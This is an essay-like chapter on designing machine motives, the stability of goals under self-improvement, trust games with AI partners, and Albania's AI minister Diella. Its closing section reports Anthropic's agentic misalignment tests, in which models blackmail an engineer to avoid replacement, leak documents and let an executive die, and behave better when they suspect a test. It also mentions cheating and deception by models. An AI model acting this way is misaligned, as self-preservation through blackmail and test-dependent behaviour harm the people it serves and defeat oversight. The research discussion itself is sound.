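Hibbard, a computer scientist, argues that "we must accept the competitive motives that humans evolved with" but can design the motives of machines. He treats a mind as a set of learning processes, each driven by rewards. In people, evolution fixed these rewards, which include food, reproduction and social emotions such as guilt and gratitude, but also xenophobia. He notes that communist governments failed when they tried to create a new kind of person. He thinks designers can set a machine's rewards and so decide what it learns to do.

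He would have machines value the long-term happiness of all humans. Designers would also set a discount rate, which fixes how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. As an invented example, suppose an entertainment gives someone 10 units of happiness this year but costs them 2 units in each of the next ten years. If each year counts half as much as the year before, the machine values the entertainment at

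10 − 2 × (0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5¹⁰) = 8.0

If each year counts 95% as much as the year before, the value is

10 − 2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) = −5.2

The impatient machine would offer the entertainment and the patient one would not. Nobody can adjust a person's impatience so directly.

J. Storrs Hall, who expects that AIs could be more honest than people, gives further reasons for hope. Genes carry no information about the society a baby will grow up in, so babies are born prepared for the nastiest. An AI could start out nice and learn selfishness only if it had to. It would not need sexual jealousy, and its makers could leave out the deference to authority that led ordinary people in Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. An AI with no fixed lifespan would also have more reason to be honest, because it might have to hide a misdeed forever.

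The hopeful argument needs four premises:

1. People betray each other largely because of motives that evolution gave them.
2. A machine can work without those motives.
3. Its makers can choose which motives to give it.
4. The machine ends up with the motives they chose.

It is plausible that evolution gave people many of their worse motives and that a machine could do without them. The weak step in the argument is assuming that, because designers can choose a machine's motives, the machine will end up with the ones they chose.

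Hibbard's own proposal shows how hard it is even to write the motive down. He wants machines to do most for the least happy people, a principle he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls. He notices that such a machine might kill someone who is inconsolably unhappy. To prevent this, he suggests that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness. The table shows how this works for three imaginary people on a scale from −10 to 10.

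| What happens | Ann | Bob | Cem | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | −8 | 3 | 6 | −8 |
| The machine kills Ann, and the dead do not count | none | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| The machine kills Ann, and the dead count as −10 | −10 | 3 | 6 | −10 |
| Ann dies naturally, and the machine makes the others as happy as possible | −10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Counting the dead removes the reason to kill Ann. But if the machine follows the rule literally, once anyone has died of any cause, the lowest score stays at −10 forever and helping the living cannot raise it. Hibbard saw a similar problem with living people whom nothing could console, and wrote only that designers should avoid it. A formula that gave extra weight to unhappy people without ignoring everyone else would avoid it. Still, this loophole is in a rule that anyone can read. If designers trained a machine on the rule, they would also have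 to worry that it had learned something else, as the CoinRun program did when it learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

Critics also told Hibbard that machines rewarded for expressions of human happiness might fill the world with smiling dolls. He called this absurd because it assumes that people can recognise human happiness better than a superintelligent machine can. His reply confuses recognising happiness with being motivated to produce it. OpenAI's o3 produced a plan and could then report to METR that it was not what the user intended. A machine could likewise distinguish dolls from people and still make dolls if training had rewarded smiles.

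Developers of today's language models choose the training text and the score, but they do not set a motive directly. The models also start out with a human inheritance. Hall points out that AIs will consist entirely of human ideas, and hopes that their makers will pick the best ones. But the training text of language models includes stories about villains, which researchers have linked to emergent misalignment.

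Hall also doubts that all makers will try to give their AI a conscience. The military and corporations sponsor much of the most advanced research, and he thinks no army wants a machine that questions orders on moral grounds. He thinks someone will almost certainly build a "superhuman psychopath", meaning an AI without a conscience. Hibbard has similar worries about machines for finance and war, so his main proposal is a public movement to regulate the motives designers give machines.

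Hall has another argument, based on the economic law of comparative advantage, that would apply even to selfish AIs. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. If you then trade 12 widgets for his eight doohickeys, you have 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. Hall concludes that AIs will gain by trading with people however productive they become.

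The law shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than robbing him. If you took over Joe's workshop and put an equally skilled worker in it, you would get 32 doohickeys a day and pay him nothing. Hall makes the same point elsewhere in the chapter, writing that any agent can further its goals more by using a resource itself than by leaving it to an agent with different goals. So the argument from trade works only while something, such as law or force, protects Joe's property.

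### De Garis and unpredictable complexity

De Garis reached a much darker view while building what he called artificial brains. Goertzel's undated profile *Hugo de Garis* describes de Garis's CAM-Brain Machine, special-purpose hardware that evolved small neural networks. A user specified what outputs a network should give for various inputs, and the machine evolved networks until one produced them. At this task, it was as fast as 10,000 personal computers of the time. De Garis planned to connect many of these networks into a brain. The machine's main limitation was that the user had to specify the exact outputs, which is hard for a skill such as dealing with other people.

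In 1989, de Garis warned that machines able to experiment on their own structure would develop attitudes that people could not be sure of. In his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, he argued that an artilect (artificial intellect) would be too complex to design piece by piece, since even a human brain has a quadrillion connections. Engineers would have to evolve it instead, and its behaviour would be "so complex as to be unpredictable, and therefore potentially threatening".

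He extended the argument in a 2012 essay, which 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarises. He wrote that artilects would not use the von Neumann architecture, the standard design in which a processor fetches its instructions and data from memory, so they would lack its determinism and predictability. People could learn how an artilect behaved only by running it, and if it turned out to be unfriendly, it would be too late.

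De Garis attributes this argument to the Terrans, and in 2001 he expected it to be their main one. Yet he calls himself a Cosmist. He admits that part of him is Terran, but the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe.

His hardware forecast has been wrong so far. He expected artilects to run on quantum computers, and memory chips to store one bit on each atom by about 2020. Today's large language models run on digital chips that do many calculations at once but still fetch instructions and data from memory. Developers also usually train the networks by adjusting their weights rather than by evolving them.

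These errors barely weaken his argument. Ordinary deterministic hardware makes behaviour repeatable but not foreseeable, as the five-state Turing machine shows. The argument also does not depend on breeding, since the CoastRunners boat was trained by reward and still surprised its makers.

He was right that people would build powerful neural networks without specifying their behaviour in detail, and would learn much of what they do by running them. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it questions, and its answers showed that the training had made it malicious. Those answers appeared in an experiment and harmed nobody, so running a system can sometimes reveal a problem before it does damage. Developers can test a model with limited powers before anyone relies on it.

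De Garis had in mind a machine so powerful that even a test would be dangerous. He estimates that the human brain handles at most

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits a second = 10¹⁶ bits a second

and that a hand-held device with one bit on each atom could handle 10⁴⁰, which is a trillion trillion times as many. This compares switching speeds and not intelligence, as he partly concedes when he adds that builders would still need principles from neuroscience to make the device intelligent. Still, if a machine were too dangerous to test, the only safe evidence would come from weaker ones, and the stronger machine might behave differently. So "too late" depends on how powerful and how well contained the machine is, and not on its complexity alone.

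### Whether good motives would last

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) set out to design an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, even after it had improved itself far beyond the human level. The Singularity Institute, which he had helped found the year before, published the work. He ruled out designs that relied on the AI being weak or believing falsehoods, because these would fail as it grew more capable. He also rejected telling it what to do in every situation.

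Yudkowsky explains what he wanted instead by imagining a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side causes fewer accidents and send the cars there, rather than take orders from either faction. His ideal AI would similarly do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

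This plan aims for fidelity to purpose, which does not require foreseeability. Someone who knows the controller's purpose can rely on it without knowing which side it will choose. De Garis missed this when he attacked the Singularity Institute in his 2012 essay. According to 33rd Square, he called it "ridiculous" and "naïve" to think that AIs could stay friendly through every change they made to themselves, because this assumes that people can anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times more capable. But if people gave a machine its motives and those motives last, they do not have to infer them from its behaviour.

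That is a big condition. Suppose that each time an AI redesigns itself, it has a 99% chance of keeping its purpose, independently of the other times. After 100 redesigns, the chance that it still has the purpose is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

If an AI has a 99.99% chance of remaining stable each time it changes itself, its chance of remaining stable through 100 changes is about 99%. An almost stable design is therefore not good enough if the AI changes itself often.

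An AI with a purpose would have a reason to give its successors the same purpose, because otherwise they would do less to achieve it. This helps if the original purpose is good, but an AI would protect a bad purpose for the same reason, so a mistake in the first version could become permanent. In 1989 de Garis argued that an AI that changed its highest values would have no higher standard for judging the change, so survival might become the only test, as it is in biology. But the AI could judge the change by its existing values, and would then reject most changes.

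He also feared that cosmic rays would damage an AI's tiny circuits and alter its goals. This is easier to prevent. If three copies of a circuit vote on each result and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

as long as the errors are independent. Voting would not catch a mistaken redesign, because all three copies would contain the same mistake.

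Hall looks for "invariants", traits that a self-improving AI would have no reason to remove. They include intelligence, an understanding of economics and the ability to give guarantees that others can trust, all of which would last because they are useful to the AI. Kindness to people who can offer nothing in return is less obviously useful, so it might not last. Hall also expects AIs to evolve whether or not people want them to, because any trait that leads to more copies will spread, even if it only makes customers buy more of the AIs that have it. For example, a chatbot that flatters people might outsell an honest one. If AIs do evolve this way, their motives would not stay purely designed, and the contrast with evolved human motives would weaken.

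Goertzel (2015) recalls in *Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky seemed more excited than frightened in the early years. Yudkowsky later became less hopeful, increasingly struck by how hard it is to define "friendly" and to make an AI keep its goals while it improves itself in ways people cannot understand.

Goertzel's opinion of the programme changed as well. In 2001 he had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. By 2015 he was criticising arguments by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also warned that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough not to. Goertzel objected that the two men showed that disaster was possible and then often discussed it as if it were likely. He also thought that they pictured every AI as maximising a fixed reward, and so mistook the dangers of one design for the dangers of AI in general.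 He preferred a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which an intelligent system has no fixed reward to maximise and keeps reorganising itself as its surroundings change.

Goertzel is right that a possible disaster is not necessarily a probable one. His point about rewards has some support from trained systems, since the CoinRun program ran past the coin that had earned its reward. If he is also right that advanced minds do not keep fixed goals, a machine that single-mindedly pursues a harmful goal is less likely, but people cannot count on machines to keep good goals either. This undermines Hibbard's hope of giving machines the right motives and then relying on them.

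### Whether to build what nobody can foresee

Goertzel writes that "we don't know and we can't know" what superhuman AI will mean for people. He compares a person trying to predict a godlike machine's actions to a cockroach trying to predict an election. But he expects a mind built by people to be far easier for them to understand than a random intelligent mind. He thinks they will understand it quite well at first, and less well once it starts to improve itself.

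That is a modest claim, because a random mind might be completely incomprehensible. Language models give the claim some support, since they learned from human writing and can discuss human concerns. But when Claude added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1, as a person would, although it had used a different method. An AI that talks like a person can therefore seem easier to understand than it is.

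Goertzel would design superhuman AI with good values, build it, and manage the risk. He argues that growth always involves risk because it leads into the unknown, and that people must also weigh the risks of not acting, since others are already developing dangerous technology for military ends. He doubts that anyone could guarantee human welfare forever. If forced to choose, he would prefer a joyful world without humans to a static, fascist one dominated by humans, though he thinks such a choice is extremely unlikely and opposes getting rid of humans by force. Someone who cares more about human survival could agree with all his predictions and still refuse to take the risk.

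| Writer | Can people design a machine's motives? | Will the motives last? | Should people build superhuman machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | Yes | He assumes so | Yes, under regulation |
| Hall | Yes, but some makers will not try | Traits useful to the machine should | Yes, with a conscience |
| Yudkowsky in 2001 | Yes, with the right design | Yes, with the right design | Yes, if they are friendly |
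| De Garis | Not reliably | Nobody can be sure | Yes, despite the danger |
| Goertzel | To some extent | Nobody can guarantee it | Yes, while managing the risk |

These writers disagree about whether people can predict or control such a machine, but all of them were willing to see one built. De Garis and the Terrans he describes accept the same argument about unpredictability but draw opposite conclusions about whether to build the machine. The decision therefore depends on what people think is worth risking, as well as on how predictable it would be.

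The Terrans' reasoning, as de Garis presents it, is that nobody can calculate the risk of extermination, so nobody can rule out that it is large, and the only way to reduce it to zero is never to build artilects. An invented example shows what the calculation would require. Suppose that superhuman AI would save 10 million lives through better medicine but might kill all 8 billion people. Counting only those lives, the expected deaths outnumber the lives saved if the chance of extermination is above

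10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125%

or 1 in 800. A Cosmist cannot show that the chance is lower than this, and a Terran cannot show that it is higher. The Terrans have a good reason to put the burden of proof on the builders, because people can end a delay but cannot undo an extinction. Goertzel's best reply is that a delay may not hold everyone back, and that those who go on building may be the most reckless.

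A ban would not remove all risk either. De Garis predicts that the Terrans will try to exterminate the Cosmists and that the resulting war will kill billions. He bases the death toll on a graph of deaths in major wars, which rises from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and he extends it to the end of this century. So few points only weakly support such a forecast. In *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel doubts that there will be another world war and expects that any such war would be about familiar things such as religion, money and national pride.

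Hibbard wants superintelligent machines to be regulated, rather than banned or left unregulated. He thinks a ban would become harder to enforce as the machines became easier to build, and that governments could use regulated machines to detect secret projects. But this would work only if the regulated machines had the motives their designers intended, and regulators would need a way to check that before relying on them to police everyone else.

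## Trust games and whether a machine can betray

Regulators who used machines to police other machines would be taking a risk, but they would not necessarily be trusting the machines. Economists separate risk from trust with the trust game. One player, the truster, chooses between a safe payment and an outcome that another player, the trustee, controls. The trustee can share a gain or keep most of it, and if the trustee keeps most of it, the truster gets less than the safe payment. The players meet once and stay anonymous, so the trustee loses nothing by being selfish.

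### Betting on a person and betting on chance

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, used the game to test whether people mind losing to a person more than losing by chance. They recruited 145 students in the Boston area. If the truster played safe, both players got $10. If the truster took the risk, the trustee chose either $15 each or $22 for the trustee and $8 for the truster.

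For comparison, other participants faced the same payments, but a draw from an urn of marbles replaced the trustee's decision. Some played alone, and others played with a recipient who got the trustee's share of the money but made no choice.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each truster how likely the $15 would have to be before they would take the risk. The trusters did not know the true probability. If it was at least as high as a truster's answer, the truster took the risk, and otherwise got $10. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because asking for better odds than they needed could only make them miss a gamble they wanted. The true probability was 29%, since 9 of the 31 trustees had chosen to share.

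Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the risk whenever the probability p was above the point where

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10

which is 2/7, also about 29%.

| What decided the outcome | Trusters | Average odds demanded | Median odds demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, playing alone | 25 | 37% | 30% |
| Chance, with a recipient | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| A trustee | 31 | 54% | 50% |

People were therefore willing to bet on the urn at close to fair odds but wanted much better ones from a person. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to a betrayal cost, an extra loss that people feel when someone has let them down. The size of that cost can be worked out for a truster who demands 54%. If x is what the bad outcome is worth to this truster, then

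15 × 0.54 + x × 0.46 = 10

so x is about $4.13. The truster would still receive $8, but treats it as though betrayal had taken away nearly $4 of it.

The same gap could arise because people dislike giving up control or judging a stranger's character. Bohnet and Zeckhauser reply that in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who took a generous wage and then shirked, which looks more like resentment of betrayal. That evidence is indirect, but the basic result has held up outside Boston. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found that people in six countries, including China, Oman and Brazil, generally demanded better odds from a person than from chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

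If people think of a machine as more like the urn than the trustee, they may accept a machine that fails more often than a person would. Suppose a human adviser gets a good result 50% of the time and a machine 40% of the time. A truster who demands at least 54% from people but only 32% from chance would turn down the adviser and use the machine.

### How people treat machine partners

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants in all to see how people play such games with an AI. They told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

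In their trust game, which 403 people played, the truster could make a safe choice that gave both players 30 points, at 2 cents a point, or take a risk and let the trustee decide. The trustee could then give both of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the truster with nothing. In the other games in the table, both players chose at the same time. The Prisoner's Dilemma (201 people) had the same payments for cooperation and betrayal, and 30 points each if both were selfish. In Chicken (204 people), two selfish players got nothing, and a cooperator with a selfish partner got 20.

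| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, truster | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, trustee | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, so distrust does not explain why they treated it worse. They took advantage of it when doing so earned them more. The Stag Hunt game (205 people) tested whether they just wanted to beat a machine, because a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Hardly anyone who expected cooperation gave up the points to finish ahead, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

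In a trust game, the truster may take the risk only in the hope of more money. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called Reciprocity, in which the partner takes a risk that cannot bring it any extra gain. The participant then chooses between splitting the money equally and taking it all. Of those who reached this choice, 43% split the money when their partner was a person, and 22% when it was an AI. People who took everything from an AI reported much less guilt than those who took everything from a person.

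Karpus and colleagues found that people exploited an AI in the trust game even when told that it was earning money for an institution. Taking points from a program may be reasonable when nobody else loses by it, since the program cannot enjoy them, but here the institution stood to earn less. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022) asked 128 adults to imagine a restaurant bill with a mistake in their favour. They were less willing to report the mistake if an AI system had produced the bill than if a waitress had, and lower guilt explained the difference, although the restaurant would lose the money in both cases. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that, in all five of its games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when they faced an AI. In some of these games, another person had delegated the decision to the AI.

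The effect varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust and Prisoner's Dilemma games with 600 people in Japan. As trustees, 56% of the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI, compared with 34% of the Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants treated people and AIs almost exactly alike. Participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt, on a scale from 0 to 6, at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

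The paper's conclusion that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan is a little too strong. Japanese trustees cooperated less with AIs than with people (56% versus 66%), and the sample was too small to rule out a modest real difference. The data also date from 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

Most of these results concern whether people will betray machines, but the trusters' choices give some evidence about whether people fear betrayal by machines. If an AI partner removed that fear, more trusters should have taken the risk with an AI than with a person. In the United States, 78% took the risk with an AI and 74% with a person, a small difference. In Japan, the rates were 79% and 68%, but with about 100 people in each group, that gap could be chance. The experiments do not settle whether betrayal aversion extends to machines, because none of them asked participants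 to state the odds they would demand from an AI.

### Betrayal and the feeling of betrayal

Philosophers distinguished trust from reliance well before these experiments. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their ill will while expecting them not to show any. Misplaced trust can end in betrayal, whereas misplaced reliance ends only in disappointment. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

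People can arrange their lives around a payroll program, as they could around Kant's habits, but neither has any good or ill will towards them. On Baier's account, then, nobody can trust a machine unless it has something like a will.

Richard Holton raised a difficulty for this account in 1994. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim. Holton proposed that trusting means relying on someone while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they come through. A driver whose car breaks down may be angry but does not normally feel betrayed by the car.

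On Holton's account, trust in machines depends partly on the user's psychology. Someone who would feel betrayed by a chatbot that revealed her secrets already trusts it, whatever goes on inside it. But her feeling doesn't show that the trust is deserved. People in Japan and the United States differ in how guilty they feel about exploiting a machine. Guilt is not the same as feeling betrayed, but the difference shows that people can have very different feelings about the same program.

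### The trusted party's reasons

Karen Jones and Russell Hardin looked instead at why the trusted party acts as it does. In 1996, Jones argued that trusting someone means being optimistic about their goodwill and competence, and expecting them to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. A language model can write kindly and can change its answer when a user writes that she is depending on it. Neither is good evidence of goodwill, because a model trained on human writing would produce kind words whether or not it had anything like kindness.

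The requirement of goodwill may be too strict even for people. Parents who have divorced bitterly can trust each other with their children while wishing each other harm. Jones later dropped the requirement, and in 2012 she described a trustworthy person as someone competent who treats the fact that another is counting on them as a compelling reason to act. A machine might come closer to that description, for example by checking its work more carefully when a user has no means of checking it. People can still dispute whether it would be acting for a reason or only behaving as if it were.

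Hardin's 2002 account does not need warmth. I trust you, he argued, when I think that your interests include mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. The trust game used by Karpus and colleagues can illustrate this if the same two players meet repeatedly and the truster plays safe forever after a betrayal. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, a loyal trustee earns on average

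70 + 35 + 17.5 + … = 140

and one who betrays in the first round earns

100 + 15 + 7.5 + … = 130

Loyalty pays as long as the chance of another round is above 3/7, or 43%.

An AI agent that keeps no memory from one job to the next has no relationship to protect in this way. The company that sells it does, because it wants customers to come back. On Hardin's account, therefore, trust should be placed in the company. Critics object that Hardin describes prudence and not trust, as in Ryan's example of the employer who treats women well only because he fears the law. Hardin can answer that his account requires the employer to have a stake in the women's interests and not merely a fear of punishment. But a company that looks after its customers only to keep their business is still a doubtful example of trustworthiness.

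### The people behind the machine

Joanna Bryson and Mark Ryan conclude that people should not speak of trusting AI. Bryson argued in 2018 that trust is appropriate only between parties who can hold each other to account, so people should hold the makers of AI accountable instead. Ryan argued in 2020 that AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so people can only rely on it and should place any trust in those who develop and use it.

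This view discourages companies from blaming their products, and it fits the Horizon case, in which people chose to defend false figures. But trusting the makers is not enough when they do not know what they have made. Betley's team did not intend to produce a model that recommended hiring a hitman. A user could have had good reason to trust those researchers completely and still have had no reason to rely on the model. Bryson and Ryan can reply that a trustworthy maker tests a system before releasing it and is candid about what remains unknown. That is a fair reply, but the user must then judge both the makers' honesty and the system's behaviour, and good evidence about one may be little help in judging the other.

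In 2022 C. Thi Nguyen argued that trust is not limited to people, and that one kind of trust is to stop questioning something. A climber who trusts her rope does not reconsider it at every move, because she could not climb if she did. People trust the ground in the same way, and an earthquake can make them feel betrayed as well as surprised.

Nguyen's account explains why trusting a machine is both useful and dangerous, as when Post Office managers stopped questioning Horizon. However, it seems to cover too much. A prisoner may never question whether the wall of his cell will hold, and a chess player may take for granted that her opponent will capture an undefended queen. It would be odd to say that the prisoner trusts the wall or the player trusts her opponent. Nguyen needs a further condition, perhaps that people have made the thing part of how they pursue their own aims, which is true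 of the climber's rope but not of the cell wall.

John Danaher argued in 2020 that robots can betray people. He distinguished deception about the outside world from deception about the robot itself. In his view, the worst kind is when a robot hides a capacity it has. For example, a household robot might turn its camera away so that its owner thinks it has stopped watching, while another sensor keeps recording.

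If an engineer designed the robot's gesture to mislead, the manufacturer seems to have betrayed the owner, and the robot is only a tool, like a bugged telephone. This explanation is less convincing if the robot learned the gesture in training and nobody at the company knew about it. The Claude model at Anthropic that learned to cheat and then misled a user about its goals is a case of this kind, since its makers were not trying to deceive that user. If treachery means acting against someone who trusts you while concealing it, a machine could meet that definition by its behaviour alone. If it also requires ill will, as Baier's account suggests, someone would have to show that the machine had a will.

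### Prediction without trust

The urn and the trustees offered the same 29% chance of a good outcome, so a well-informed forecaster would have made the same forecast for both. People still asked for much better odds from the trustees than from the urn, so they were weighing something besides the probability of losing.

Complete predictability would make trust unnecessary, because trust is for situations in which someone can still let you down. A truster who could read the trustee's answer before choosing would take the risk if the answer was to share and the $10 if it was not. Similarly, a father who follows his daughter's phone on a map all evening knows where she is without trusting her to be there.

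Someone can be predictable without being trustworthy. If a burglar breaks in whenever the car is gone from the drive, a householder who knows this can leave a car there, but the burglar is still untrustworthy. So even where machines are more predictable than people, that does not make them more trustworthy. It may make them easier to manage, which is enough for many purposes.

Trust still has a practical advantage over a bare forecast, because knowing why someone behaved well can help predict what they will do in situations their record does not cover. An accountant who is honest because she cares about her clients will probably stay honest when nobody checks the books, while one who is honest because of the audits may not. Hardin would count this as a prediction too, based on what the accountant wants. People often have a machine's record but little evidence about why it behaved well, so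 they should be more cautious about predicting what it will do in new situations.

Being predictable can also harm whoever is being relied on. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 experiments, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". Her example is a self-driving car that waits at a junction because no driver lets it in. Other drivers know that a human driver in that position might eventually push forward.

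### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella was to oversee all public procurement contracts and that Rama called it immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Diella's avatar told parliament that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to, and that its loyalty was mathematical, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

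Diella's actual powers were much smaller than the announcement suggested. It started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that guided citizens through the government's online services. Digi24 quotes Rama as saying that the government was making Diella responsible only for processing data and answering quickly, not for governing or making final decisions. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) still reported that Diella would "eventually" help with tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that the system had become an autonomous decision-maker.

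The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs the system. Anliker reports in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that the agency developed Diella with Microsoft and answers directly to the prime minister. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people in December 2025, including AKSHI's director and her deputy. Both went under house arrest. At the end of January, prosecutors had not yet formally charged either of them, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026).

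IntelliNews reports that by August 2026 prosecutors were accusing senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors have not proved these accusations in court. The investigation was still growing. Police arrested a businessman in August, and in September Albanian Insider Agency's *Dosja “AKSHI”/ Apeli vendos nesër për Ergys Agasin* (2026) reported that an appeals court was about to rule on his pretrial restrictions.

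The accusations are against the agency's officials, and none of these reports claims that anyone used Diella to rig a tender. At a December 2025 meeting attended by Vladimir Putin, Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, repeated a story that the AI minister itself had stolen money. Holod traced the story to a satirical Croatian website.

A company that wanted to corrupt a tender could bribe the people who run the software, even though the software itself has no relatives to favour and takes no bribes. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* argues that a system nobody can audit might even make collusion safer, because someone could alter the code or training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Rama joked at a conference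 in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

Handing tenders to a machine would also concentrate the risk of corruption. Suppose that 100 officials each handle one tender, and the 5 who are corrupt rig theirs. If one machine handles all 100 tenders and there is a 5% chance that its operator is corrupt, the average number at risk is still 5, but all 100 could be rigged at once. But inspectors would have only one operator to watch instead of 100 officials, and a machine that kept complete records could make their work easier. Whether Diella would reduce corruption therefore depends on whether people outside the agency and the prime minister's office can examine it.

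The case supports Bryson and Ryan on deliberate corruption, since calling the machine incorruptible gave Albanians no assurance about the agency that controlled it. It does not support the stronger view that only trust in the operators matters. Even if every official at AKSHI were honest, bidders would still need to know how often Diella misjudged tenders, and it has no public record of judging any.

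Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, says the government broke an agreement with her. She says her contract covered only the online assistant and that nobody asked her about using them for a minister. She is suing the government, Rama, AKSHI and a state-owned company. The government calls the lawsuit meaningless. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported in March that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to go ahead, and that Bisha was asking for €1 million.

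## Language models placed as trusted employees

Diella has no track record, but researchers have tested other language models by giving them jobs in simulated companies, with access to private information they could use against the people they worked for. Anthropic published the best-known of these tests in June 2025. It was testing for what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues a goal by harmful means, against the wishes of the people it works for.

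### The blackmail test

Nolan (2025) describes the main test in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. A model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to expose him.

Anthropic tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some of the other models resorted to it far less often.

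The researchers varied two kinds of pressure. The company could threaten to replace the model or adopt plans that conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either was enough to make some models act harmfully, for example by leaking confidential documents to a competitor. In the most extreme scenario, with both pressures, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

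The researchers also tried instructing the models not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage. This made harmful actions less common but did not stop them. An employer who wants to prevent blackmail therefore needs the program around the model to limit what it can do, for example by holding outgoing emails for approval.

### Contrived choices, suspected tests and role-play

The obvious objection is that the scenarios were rigged. The researchers conceded that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that a real workplace would usually offer other options. They called the lethal scenario extremely contrived. According to Nolan, they replied that the models had reasoned that harm was the best way to reach their goal, rather than causing it by accident, and that models from different companies behaved alike. That is a fair defence of the test as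 a warning, but the 96% blackmail rate in this scenario is not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

A model might also behave badly because it recognises a test in which nobody can get hurt. The 2025 study checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was in a test. This suggests that suspecting a test made the model behave better. Gurnee and colleagues, who built the J-lens, found stronger evidence when they suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

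The third objection is that the models were only playing a part. An email about an affair, placed next to one about a replacement, looks like the start of a thriller. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely accept this explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was on conversations in which the model could not use tools. When the model was put in charge of an email account, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

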